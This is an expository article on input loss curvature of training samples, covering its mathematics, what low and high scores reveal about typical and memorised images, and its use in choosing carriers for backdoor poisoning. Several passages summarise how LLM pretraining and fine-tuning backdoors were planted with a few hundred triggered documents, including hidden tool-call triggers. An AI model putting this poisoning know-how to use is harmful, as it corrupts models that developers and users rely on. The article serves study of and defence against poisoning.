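# Input loss curvature of training samples: what it says about learnability and about exposure to data poisoning

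## Training samples, loss and data poisoning: the background

Input loss curvature measures how sharply a classifier's error (its loss) on a single training sample curves when the sample changes slightly and the model's weights stay fixed. Researchers first studied it as a way to make classifiers harder to fool. Since 2023 they have also used it to separate clean training images from cluttered ones and ordinary images from memorised ones. One group has used it to pick the samples best suited to a data poisoning attack.

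### Loss, gradient and decision boundary

CIFAR-10 is a standard image dataset with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and frog. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, so an image classifier receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier uses its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to turn that list into ten probabilities, one per class.

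The loss scores a single prediction. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. A truck photograph that gets a probability of 0.9 for "truck" has a loss of about 0.1. The loss rises to about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5 and to about 4.6 at 0.01.

This loss depends on both the weights and the pixels. Training changes the weights and keeps the photograph fixed. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of slopes with one entry per weight, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One can also fix the weights of a trained model and change the photograph. The gradient then has 3,072 entries, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value increases. To fool the classifier, an attacker follows this gradient to raise the loss until the image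 crosses the decision boundary, the surface in the space of possible images where the classifier's answer switches from "truck" to something else.

The two are easy to confuse because much of the literature on "loss curvature" concerns curvature with respect to the weights. As Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) point out in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, researchers have studied that kind at length for its connection with how well a model generalises to new data. Far fewer have studied how the loss curves as a data point moves.

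### The Hessian in two pixels

The gradient gives the slope of the loss, and curvature is the rate at which that slope changes. For a single input value, curvature is the ordinary second derivative. If the input is a small photograph with 3,072 values, the loss has a second derivative for every pair of values. The input Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives, and it has more than nine million entries.

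Suppose that the loss near a two-pixel image is (a + b)², where a and b are the changes in brightness of the two pixels. Every second derivative equals 2, including the mixed one, so the Hessian is a two-by-two matrix full of 2s. If both pixels are brightened by the same amount, the loss curves steeply upward. If one is brightened and the other darkened by the same amount, a + b stays at zero and the loss doesn't change. These two directions are the eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvatures along them, 4 and 0, are its eigenvalues. Changing one pixel at a time would give a curvature of 2 for each pixel, but wouldn't show that all the curvature lies in one direction.

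For a CIFAR-10 photograph, the Hessian matrix of the loss with respect to the input has 3,072 eigenvalues. If any of them is large, positive or negative, the loss bends sharply in some direction. If all of them are near zero, the loss around the photograph is close to a plane, though the plane may be tilted. For example, a loss of 5a, where a is an input value, has a steep gradient but no curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that only a few eigenvalues are large in practice. Researchers estimate a summary of the matrix from a handful of gradients rather than computing the whole matrix for every training sample.

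The same paper explains why bending matters to someone trying to fool the model. For a small change r, the loss is roughly

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr,

where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. Say the slope is 1 and the loss must rise by 1 to reach the decision boundary. On a flat loss surface the attacker has to move the image a distance of 1. If the surface also bends upward along the slope with an eigenvalue of 4, the condition becomes r + 2r² = 1, and a distance of 0.5 is enough. So high curvature brings the boundary closer, provided that the loss and the gradient are the same in both cases. Two different photographs rarely share a loss and a gradient, which is a reason for caution when anyone uses curvature to rank samples against each other.

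### Kinds of data poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker plants altered samples in the training data to make the resulting model misbehave. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, contrast this with evasion, where the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model. Poisoning is feasible because developers collect data from sources they can't fully check. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, cites an estimate that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image dataset by buying expired web domains that the dataset still pointed to.

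An indiscriminate poisoning attack, also called an availability attack, aims to make the model worse overall. Label flipping is the simple method, but according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), it may require poisoning a large percentage of the samples, and developers can usually detect the damage in their ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack aims to change the model's output on a particular test input, called the target sample. For example, the attacker might want the model to classify one specific photograph of a truck as "frog" and not care how it classifies any other image.

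In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small yellow square in the corner of the picture, and a target class, such as "airplane". If the attack succeeds, the classifier labels any picture with the square as an airplane and classifies all other pictures normally. The training images to which the attacker adds the square are called carriers.

In the original 2017 version of this attack, known as dirty-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the square on frogs and trucks and changes their labels to "airplane". The square is the only feature these images share that predicts the label, so the model learns it quickly, but anybody who opens the file sees a frog with the wrong label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker stamps the square only on real airplanes and leaves the labels alone, so the images pass inspection. However, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Strategic Sample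 Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* that a clean-label poisoned sample already fits the target class. A model can recognize the airplane by its wings without relying much on the square, so clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, as NIST notes.

This difference matters for curvature. The features of a clear, typical frog conflict with the new label it gets in a dirty-label attack, while those of a clear, typical airplane match the label it keeps in a clean-label attack. The best images for carrying the poison may therefore differ between the two attacks.

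Researchers judge a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the poisoned model assigns to the target class. They also check accuracy on clean inputs, since poor accuracy there would reveal the attack. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean training samples, so adding 500 poisoned images to 50,000 clean ones gives a rate of 1%. Some papers, including *NT-ML* (2025), divide by the total number of clean and poisoned samples instead. The difference is negligible at 1%, but a rate of 10% under the first definition is about 9% under the second.

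In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned ResNet18, a common image network, for ten epochs on ten classes of photographs. The model assigned 42% of triggered images to the attacker's chosen class at a poisoning rate of 5%, and 88% at a rate of 15%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 96% in both cases, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

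### Which samples, and how many

More poison generally makes a backdoor stronger but also more likely to be discovered. An attacker limited to a few hundred carriers therefore benefits from choosing them well. Most published attacks use randomly chosen carriers. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that random choice treats all samples as equally useful, so some of the carriers contribute little.

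Defenders also have limited resources and cannot inspect every image in a very large dataset, so a reliable way to predict which images are likely to carry a trigger would help them decide which to check first. Defences that remove suspicious training data tend to assume that poisoned samples look different from regular ones. If the most ordinary images were the best carriers, that assumption would be least reliable for the most effective poisoned samples, at least when the trigger is hard to see.

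The best-known recent evidence on how little poisoned data an attack needs comes from language models. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported the largest pretraining poisoning experiments up to then, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document consisted of the opening of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (words or fragments of words). The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

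The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on over twenty times more clean text than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The same held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

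The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to other behaviours. Gibberish is easy to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive realistic safety training. *SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a hidden tool call in a 4-billion-parameter model. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no run succeeded with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), 2,500 poisoned documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens produced a backdoor that fired on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each, and 50,000 documents did no better. That study used only one training run per setting.

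Souly and colleagues built their poison from the openings of ordinary documents, cut off at random points, and didn't examine whether some documents work better than others. It isn't clear that attackers would care. In its account of the study, Anthropic argues that attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their material into a training set at all, rather than by the exact number of examples. An attacker with that difficulty uses whatever documents are available. Choosing samples carefully helps an attacker who has many to choose from but can alter only a few, such as a third party who supplies the whole dataset. Li and colleagues assume this situation.

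### How curvature entered the subject

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied robustness rather than poisoning. They found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, sharply lowers the curvature of the loss around test images. To check whether the lower curvature caused the robustness, they trained networks with a direct penalty on curvature and no adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, a normal ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. The penalty raised this to 36%, close to the 44% from adversarial training, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95% to 81%. They wanted to reduce curvature everywhere and were not concerned with which images had more of it.

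In *Samples with Low Loss Curvature Improve Data Efficiency* (2023), Garg and Roy computed a curvature score for every CIFAR-10 training image and found unexpectedly many with scores close to zero. Many of the same images scored close to zero whatever the network's architecture. These low-curvature images were centred, uncluttered and typical of their class, whereas high-curvature images had confusing backgrounds or odd angles. Garg and Roy used the low-curvature images as a coreset, a small subset that stands in for the whole training set. Small coresets chosen this way beat those chosen by other methods by up to 9%.

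Later that year Garg and colleagues studied samples with high curvature. They proposed averaging curvature over training to measure, with little computation, how far a network has memorised a sample, and found that mislabelled and unusual images score highest. In October 2023 Li and colleagues applied the idea to backdoor attacks. They measured how the loss gradient changes when the trigger is added to an image, and used low values to narrow down which images should carry the trigger.

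Together, these papers suggest that samples with low curvature are typical of their class, that typical samples are easy to learn, and that attackers can best exploit samples that are easy to learn. These claims aren't equally well supported. The first rests largely on people looking at ranked pictures. For the second, Garg and Roy offer little more than a remark that curvature might serve as a metric for "learnability", which has no settled definition. It can reasonably mean how early, how stably and with how little data a model learns to classify a sample correctly.

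The third link is the most doubtful. Li and colleagues also report that the most useful poisoned samples are those that the model learns and then forgets during training, which is not what one would expect of samples that are easy to learn. The two findings may be compatible, since a clear picture of a frog may be easy to learn as a frog and hard to learn as an airplane. But in that case the first two links describe how easy the picture is to learn under its true label, while the attacker benefits from how hard it is to learn under the false one.

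## What input loss curvature measures

Papers linking curvature to typical images, memorisation and poisoning all start from the same matrix but don't all compute the same score from it, so a sample can look flat under one score and sharply curved under another.

Write ℓ(x) for the loss of a trained classifier on a sample x with label y. The input Hessian H then has the entries

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²ℓ / ∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

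The Hessian depends on the sample, its label and the model. Retraining the network from a different random start gives the same photograph a different Hessian, so "the curvature of a photograph" always means its curvature under a particular model or an average of models.

### From a matrix to one number

To rank samples, researchers have to reduce the eigenvalues of H to a single number. The simplest candidate is the trace, Tr(H), which is the sum of the diagonal entries and also of the eigenvalues. Adding independent random noise with a small variance ε² to every input value raises the loss by about ½ε²Tr(H) on average. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) derives a formula of this kind for cross-entropy.

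Upward and downward bends cancel in the trace. Suppose the loss near a two-pixel image is 1.5a² − 1.5b², where a and b are again the changes in the two pixels. The surface curves up along one pixel and down along the other, with eigenvalues 3 and −3, so the trace is 0, the same as for a plane. Squaring the matrix squares its eigenvalues, so they can no longer cancel, and Tr(H²) is 9 + 9 = 18. Tr(H²) also equals the sum of the squares of all the entries of H, called the squared Frobenius norm. For the matrix full of 2s in the earlier two-pixel example, the four squared entries add up to 16, and so do the squared eigenvalues, 4² + 0².

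Squaring also gives large eigenvalues more weight. A sample with four eigenvalues of 3 has a trace of 12 and a Tr(H²) of 36. A sample with a single eigenvalue of 7 has a trace of 7 and a Tr(H²) of 49, so the two measures rank the samples' curvature in opposite orders.

Papers use the term "input loss curvature" inconsistently. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (Ravikumar, Soufleri et al., 2024) defines it as the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of H and writes this as Tr(H), but the two are equal only if no eigenvalue is negative. In its experiments, it estimates Tr(H²) instead. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu et al., 2026) uses the squared Frobenius norm, averaged over the models that a randomised training procedure could produce.

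That last paper, from October 2026, applies the measure to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The average curvature of the training images rose as the models came to reproduce them. But the curvature of an individual face photograph didn't predict how often the model copied it. A score's average over a dataset can evidently be informative even when the score fails to rank the individual samples. The loss in a diffusion model is a squared error, though, and behaves differently from a classifier's.

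### Estimating Tr(H²) without the matrix

Hutchinson's trace estimator, which dates from 1990, avoids building H at all. Draw a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, each independent of the others. For any square matrix A,

vᵀAv = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

When i and j are equal, vᵢvⱼ is 1. When they differ, vᵢvⱼ is as often +1 as −1 and averages zero. Over many draws only the diagonal survives, so the average of vᵀAv is Tr(A). Now put H² in place of A. Because H is symmetric, vᵀH²v = (Hv)ᵀ(Hv), which is the squared length of the vector Hv. Hence

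Tr(H²) = E‖Hv‖²,

where E stands for the average over random draws of v.

The matrix full of 2s shows how this estimate works and how noisy it is. For v = (1, 1), Hv is (4, 4), which has a squared length of 32. For v = (1, −1), Hv is zero. The other two sign patterns repeat these values, so the average is 16, the correct value, but any single draw gives either 32 or 0. When the image is large and H has one dominant eigenvalue whose eigenvector is spread over many pixels, the average of ten draws still has a standard deviation of about 45% of the true value.

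It remains to find Hv. Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the input moves by a small amount hv, the gradient changes by roughly hHv, so

Hv ≈ [g(x + hv) − g(x)] / h.

This finite-difference approximation requires computing one gradient at x and one more for each draw, and storing only a few image-sized vectors at a time.

*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses a method from 1994 that computes Hv exactly, without finite differences, in about the time it takes to compute one gradient. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) combines Hessian-vector products with the Lanczos algorithm, a standard iterative procedure, to recover the leading eigenvectors. So finite differences aren't needed to save computing time, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues preferred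 them because a second derivative describes the loss at a single point and may pick up detail too local to matter, whereas a larger step measures how the gradient varies across a neighbourhood. The step length h therefore determines what the score measures.

### Two curvature scores

Both commonly used scores are based on CURE, the curvature penalty that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added to training. They began with the formula above, using normally distributed entries instead of ±1. Averaging over many random directions at every training step would be slow, so they used a single direction instead. To get this direction, they took the sign of each entry of the loss gradient and scaled the resulting vector to length one. They used a step size of 1.5.

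The argument for this shortcut was that the loss gradient tends to point in the direction where the loss curves most. In an ordinary network, the two directions are only partly aligned. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector was 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. After adversarial fine-tuning, it was 0.90.

Garg and Roy took over the single direction for their coreset work. Their score is

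γ(x) = ‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖, with z = sign g(x) / ‖sign g(x)‖ and h = 3.

The paper introduces γ through Hutchinson's estimator, but the derivation doesn't really apply, because Hutchinson's formula needs an average over random directions and γ uses one fixed direction. In the two-pixel example, a step along (1, −1) would give a score of zero on a surface with a curvature of 4. If a single eigenvalue λ dominates and the step is short, γ equals hλ times the cosine between z and the top eigenvector. Two images with the same curvature and cosines of 0.43 and 0.86 would then get scores that differ by a factor of two.

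There is some evidence that measuring curvature along one direction is a workable shortcut. During CURE fine-tuning, an estimate of the Frobenius norm from 100 random directions fell along with the directional penalty. But those curves are averages over 1,000 images, taken while the network was changing. They suggest that the penalty flattens a network, and are only weak evidence that curvature along one direction ranks images correctly within a fixed network.

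Garg and colleagues went back to random directions for their work on memorisation:

Curv(x) = (1/nT) Σₜ Σᵢ ‖gₜ(x + hvᵢ) − gₜ(x)‖²,

where gₜ is the gradient at training epoch t, T is the number of epochs, n is 10 and h is 0.001. They left out the factor 1/h² because they only compare samples with each other. They average over epochs because curvature rises and then falls in the course of training.

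| | Garg and Roy | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One, from the sign of the gradient | Ten random vectors of ±1 entries |
| Change per input value on CIFAR-10 | 0.054 | 0.001 |
| Total length of the step | 3 | 0.055 |
| Result | Length of the gradient change | Average squared length |
| Model | A trained network, sometimes summed over several | Every epoch of one training run |

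If both papers scale pixels the same way, the first step is about 54 times as long as the second. The two scores therefore measure curvature over different distances from an image, as well as in different directions.

Garg and colleagues tried values of h between 0.01 and 0.0001 and kept the one that best matched an existing set of memorisation scores, which other researchers had obtained by training thousands of networks. They then report a close match with those scores as support for the measure. Tuning a step size can't produce such a match by itself, but it means the test isn't fully independent. Ravikumar and colleagues found their results stable for steps from 0.1 to 0.001 and for 5, 10 or 20 draws, which partly eases this concern.

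The random-direction estimator is still in use, though it is not always averaged over epochs. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) computes it only once, after epoch 2 for MNIST and after epoch 5 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### Why the cross-entropy loss bends

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. Write f(x) for the list of logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities pₖ by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is

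ℓ = log Σₖ exp(fₖ) − f_y.

The first derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in the position of the label and zeros elsewhere. The second derivative is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. The second derivative doesn't depend on the label, because f_y enters the loss linearly.

The logits in turn depend on the pixels. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of slopes ∂fₖ/∂xᵢ. By the chain rule, the input gradient is Jᵀ(p − e_y). Differentiating this product with respect to x gives two terms:

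H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − [k = y]) ∇²fₖ,

where [k = y] is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first term comes from the bend in the softmax and the logarithm. The second comes from the curvature of the logits themselves.

When the input moves in a direction u, each logit changes at a certain rate. The first term's contribution to the curvature along u is the variance of these rates across the classes, with each class weighted by its predicted probability. A variance can't be negative, so diag(p) − ppᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, as *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) also proves. The variance is zero if all the logits change at the same rate, since softmax ignores a shared shift, or if a single class has all the probability.

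Suppose the logits of two classes have slopes of +1 and −1. The variance of the slopes is 1 when each class has probability 0.5, but about 0.04 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, so confidence alone reduces the curvature 25-fold. Halving the slopes while keeping the probabilities at 0.5 reduces the curvature to a quarter. Low curvature can therefore come from a confident output or from a small Jacobian, meaning that the logits barely change with the pixels, and a single curvature score is not enough to tell which. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* warns more generally that output scale, effective rank, probability weighting and the logits' own curvature can each affect how a loss ranks things.

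Most of the image networks in this literature use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the pixels, so their second derivatives are zero except at the kinks where two pieces meet. An image almost never lies exactly on a kink, so the second term of H vanishes and only the first remains. Singla and colleagues used this fact to compute the input Hessian of ReLU networks in closed form.

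H can therefore have only a few non-zero eigenvalues. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) puts the limit at the number of classes, and the limit drops by one because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss. For a ten-class ReLU network on a CIFAR-10 image, H has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues out of 3,072. This largely explains why researchers find so few large eigenvalues in practice.

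It also weakens the standard reason for squaring. If H has no negative eigenvalues, then eigenvalues of 3 and −3 can't occur together, and the plain trace would be enough. Squaring is still useful when a finite step crosses kinks or when a network has curved activation functions, as does MobileNetV3, which Garg and Roy included in their comparison of architectures.

The Hessian's independence from the label matters more for poisoning. With the weights held fixed, a ReLU network has the same input Hessian for a frog image whether it is labelled "frog" or "airplane", although the loss and gradient differ greatly. So when an attacker relabels an image, its local curvature changes only through what the network learns from the new label.

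Singla and colleagues show that when there are many classes and the network is confident in its prediction, the Hessian H has approximately one non-zero eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is almost parallel to the gradient. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they found that adding the Hessian to a gradient-based explanation changed little for confident predictions but could change a lot for uncertain ones. A single adversarial direction is therefore a reasonable summary of local curvature for images the network classifies confidently, and is least dependable for images it classifies with low confidence.

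None of this holds automatically for other losses. Granziol works with squared error for a model with one output f, where

H = ∇f∇fᵀ + (f − y)∇²f.

This expression contains no probabilities, so confidence doesn't flatten the loss. The second term shrinks as the model fits the sample more closely, leaving a term that depends only on the model's slope.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier has one input x, a weight of 2 and two possible labels, +1 and −1. It predicts +1 when 2x is positive. For a sample with true label y, the margin is m = 2xy, which is positive when the prediction is correct and grows with confidence in the correct label. The probability of the correct label is q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The gradient of the loss with respect to x has size 2(1 − q), and the second derivative is 4q(1 − q).

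The last column below gives the change in the gradient after an adversarial step of 3, as in γ. The weight is 2, so this step lowers the margin by 6.

| Margin | Probability of the correct label | Local curvature | Gradient change, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.027 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 | 0.036 |

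Local curvature is highest on the decision boundary and falls off equally on both sides. A point that the classifier gets confidently wrong, with a margin of −5, has the same curvature as a point with a margin of 5, although their losses are about 5 and 0.007. Low curvature alone therefore can't show that a model has learned a sample correctly, and it should be read together with the loss. A network that has fitted its whole training set has few confidently misclassified points, but after two or five epochs there may be many.

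The long adversarial step reverses the order of the points at margins 0 and 5. The point at 0 moves to −6, and its gradient grows from 1.0 to 2.0. The point at 5 starts with almost no gradient, but the step moves it across the boundary to −1, where the gradient is 1.46, so it looks more curved than the point on the boundary. The score peaks at a margin of 3, because a step from 3 to −3 is centred on the boundary, where the loss bends most. Points look flat under this score if the step doesn't bring them near the boundary, like the one at 10, or if they start far on the wrong side.

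Flipping a label changes a sample's margin from 5 to −5. The local curvature stays at 0.027, as the general formula requires, but the long-step score drops from 1.45 to 0.013 because the adversarial direction reverses. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether relabelling a sample changed its curvature if they used different measures.

Whether anything like this reversal happens in image networks depends on whether a step of 3 is large enough to push images across the boundary. In results from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a single step along the sign of the gradient, changing each colour value by 4 levels out of 255, cut an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 38%. The step in γ changes each value by 0.054, which is about 14 levels if the pixels run from 0 to 1, and 3 or 4 levels if the step comes after the usual normalisation. Either way, it is probably large enough for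 many images.

Garg and Roy report that their choice of h made little difference. This fits the example if the images at the bottom of their ranking resemble the point at margin 10, which is flat at either scale. Rankings that agree at the bottom would be enough for picking a small coreset, but they could still differ in the middle, where a point at margin 5 can count as flat or steeply curved depending on h.

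Any such score is also limited in how finely it can distinguish between the flattest samples. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), which is about predicting sets of plausible labels, points out that softmax saturates once confidence passes roughly 0.99, so a sample ten times as far from the boundary gets practically the same score. Curvature behaves similarly. It is 0.0002 at a margin of 10 and 0.00000001 at a margin of 20, and both values look like zero on a histogram. Saturation may partly explain why so many CIFAR-10 images have near-zero curvature, and why many of them are the same images across different architectures. These could be the images that every network classifies with great confidence.

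### Loss curvature and the decision boundary

The loss can be curved even where the decision boundary is straight. Garg and Roy describe low curvature as smoothness of the decision boundary around a sample, a common description that is wrong if taken literally. If the one-dimensional classifier is given a second pixel that it ignores, its decision boundary is a straight line in the plane, but the loss curvature on that line is still 1.0, all of it perpendicular to the boundary.

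Loss curvature can also change when the decision boundary does not move. Doubling the weight from 2 to 4 leaves every predicted label the same, but it raises the curvature at x = 0 from 1 to 4 and lowers the curvature at x = 2.5 from 0.027 to 0.0007.

How much a boundary bends depends on the second derivatives of the logits, since the boundary is where two logits tie. In a ReLU network those derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The boundary consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, and the exact Hessian at a sample contains no information about how the pieces meet. A finite step can pick some of this up. If p′ and J′ are the probabilities and slopes after the step, the change in the gradient splits into

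Jᵀ(p′ − p) + (J′ − J)ᵀ(p′ − e_y).

The first part reflects the change in predicted probabilities. The second reflects the change in slopes as the step crosses kinks, and only this part can detect a bent boundary. Both scores add the two parts.

It is safer to describe input loss curvature as the sensitivity of the loss gradient to a small change in the sample than as a measure of how smooth the decision boundary is nearby. The two are easy to confuse because, when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned networks on adversarial images, the loss became flatter and so did the boundaries in the cross-sections they plotted. But that result compares one network with another, and it doesn't follow that the images with the flattest loss inside a single network have the smoothest boundaries near them. In a two-dimensional toy network that Garg and colleagues trained, curvature fell late in training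 while the boundary hardly moved.

### Curvature in the weights

Curvature with respect to the weights is better studied and uses a different Hessian. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) bounds the eigenvalues of that Hessian. Researchers usually compute this Hessian from the summed loss of all training samples, so the resulting matrix describes the solution that training found and can't rank the samples.

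Even when computed for a single sample's loss, input curvature and weight curvature can rank two samples in opposite orders. In the logistic example with label +1 and weight w, the curvature with respect to x is w²q(1 − q), and the curvature with respect to w is x²q(1 − q). At x = 0, which is on the decision boundary, the input curvature is 1.0 and the weight curvature is 0, because changing the weight can't alter the prediction for an input of zero. At x = 2.5 they are 0.027 and 0.042, so the boundary sample has the higher input curvature but the lower weight curvature. Findings about "flat minima", which concern curvature in the weights, therefore can't be assumed to hold for samples with low input curvature.

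### Inputs made of text

A photograph can become slightly brighter, but text reaches a language model as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the loss has no derivative with respect to a token. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and one can differentiate the loss with respect to those numbers or to the hidden states that later layers compute from them. For text, "input loss curvature" has to mean curvature with respect to one of these.

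A small step away from an embedding generally lands on a point that corresponds to no token, so curvature computed on embeddings describes the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody can type. The scale of the score is also arbitrary. Multiplying all embeddings by 10 and dividing the weights applied to them by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks Tr(H²) by a factor of 10,000. Document length also affects the score, because averaging the loss over a long document reduces the curvature at each token.

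The choice of layer matters just as much. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (2026) examines the final hidden state of a transformer. If the softmax is saturated, even a noticeable change in that state produces almost no curvature in the loss. In the usual design, the logits are also a fixed linear function of the final state, so J is the same for every text. Curvature at that layer then varies only with the predicted probabilities and doesn't measure how strongly the model reacts to the words themselves. Curvature at the embeddings could measure this, but it would have the other problems.

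Li and colleagues' score for images uses the trigger itself as the direction of the step. Applying this kind of score to text is also difficult because inserting a trigger phrase makes the input longer. The coordinates of the clean and triggered versions then no longer match, so there is no simple way to subtract one gradient from the other.

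## Which samples have low curvature: typical, atypical and memorised examples

Garg and Roy computed γ, the score based on one adversarial step of length 3, for all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The histograms showed a broad hump of images with moderate curvature and a tall, narrow peak close to zero. The networks were trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which had no added term to produce this peak by rewarding flatness around particular images.

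Adding up each image's scores across several networks shows whether the same images make up the peak each time. Since γ can't be negative, the sum stays near zero only if the image scores near zero in every network. More than 2,000 images, about 4% of the dataset, stayed in the peak across five ResNet-18s with different random starts, and a similar number stayed across six architectures, from AlexNet to DenseNet-121. This overlap can't be chance, because if each of the six peaks held a random fifth of the images, only about three images would be in all of them.

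Garg and Roy conclude that the flatness is an intrinsic property of the dataset rather than an accident of training. The agreement supports that, but the property may only be that every network classifies these images with near certainty.

### Ten images per class

Garg and Roy summed γ over ten ResNet-18s and displayed the ten images with the lowest curvature and the ten with the highest in each class, to see what they had in common. In the low-curvature images, the object is centred, whole and of the usual shape, with little or nothing distracting behind it. The high-curvature images include a deer in a fiery landscape, a truck seen from behind, a blue plane and a yellow frog.

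The same contrast appears with a different estimator and on other datasets. Garg and colleagues, who estimated curvature along random directions and averaged it over training, found that the handwritten digits in MNIST with the lowest curvature are easy to read. Those with the highest curvature include fours that could be nines, ones that could be sevens, and some clear labelling errors. Ravikumar and colleagues saw a similar difference in five classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using a single ResNet-18.

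However, the CIFAR-10 display covers only 0.2% of the images at each end of the ranking. It omits most of the 2,000 images in the shared peak and everything from the middle of the ranking. The researchers also knew which images had low curvature scores when they judged them.

Extreme examples can make a weak relationship look strong. Suppose flatness and typicality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of only 0.3. The ten flattest of 5,000 images would then be, on average, about as typical as an image at the 83rd percentile. A page of these images would look typical, even though flatness would be a poor guide to how typical any one image was.

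### The match with memorisation scores

There are better numbers for the high end of the ranking, thanks to the memorisation scores that Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang published in 2020. An image's memorisation score is

Pr[correct when the image is in the training set] − Pr[correct when it is not],

where the probabilities are over random training runs. If networks classify a clear truck correctly 100% of the time when they have trained on it and 98% of the time when they haven't, its score is 0.02. A frog labelled "airplane" might get 100% and 0%, which is a score of 1. Feldman and Zhang estimated the scores by training thousands of networks on random portions of the data and comparing those that had seen an image with those that hadn't.

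A low memorisation score usually means that networks trained without an image still get it right, so a low score is a reasonable proxy for being typical. But an image that networks get wrong whether or not they have trained on it also scores near zero, and it isn't typical.

Garg and colleagues compared their curvature scores with these memorisation scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. They trained networks with and without weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The last column covers only the 5,000 most memorised images of CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and the 50,000 most memorised images of ImageNet.

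| Dataset | Weight decay | All training images | Most memorised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| ImageNet | Yes | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet | No | 0.66 | 0.82 |

They regard this as a close match because the lists are so long, with 50,000 entries for CIFAR-100 and over a million for ImageNet. Two unrelated vectors this long have a cosine near zero if their entries are as often negative as positive. But curvature scores are never negative, and memorisation scores rarely are. For unrelated lists of non-negative numbers, the expected cosine is the product of two ratios, each list's mean divided by its root mean square. If each list has a standard deviation equal to its mean, both ratios are 0.71 and the expected cosine is 0.5. So the values of 0.82 and 0.72 should be compared with about 0.5, not 0.

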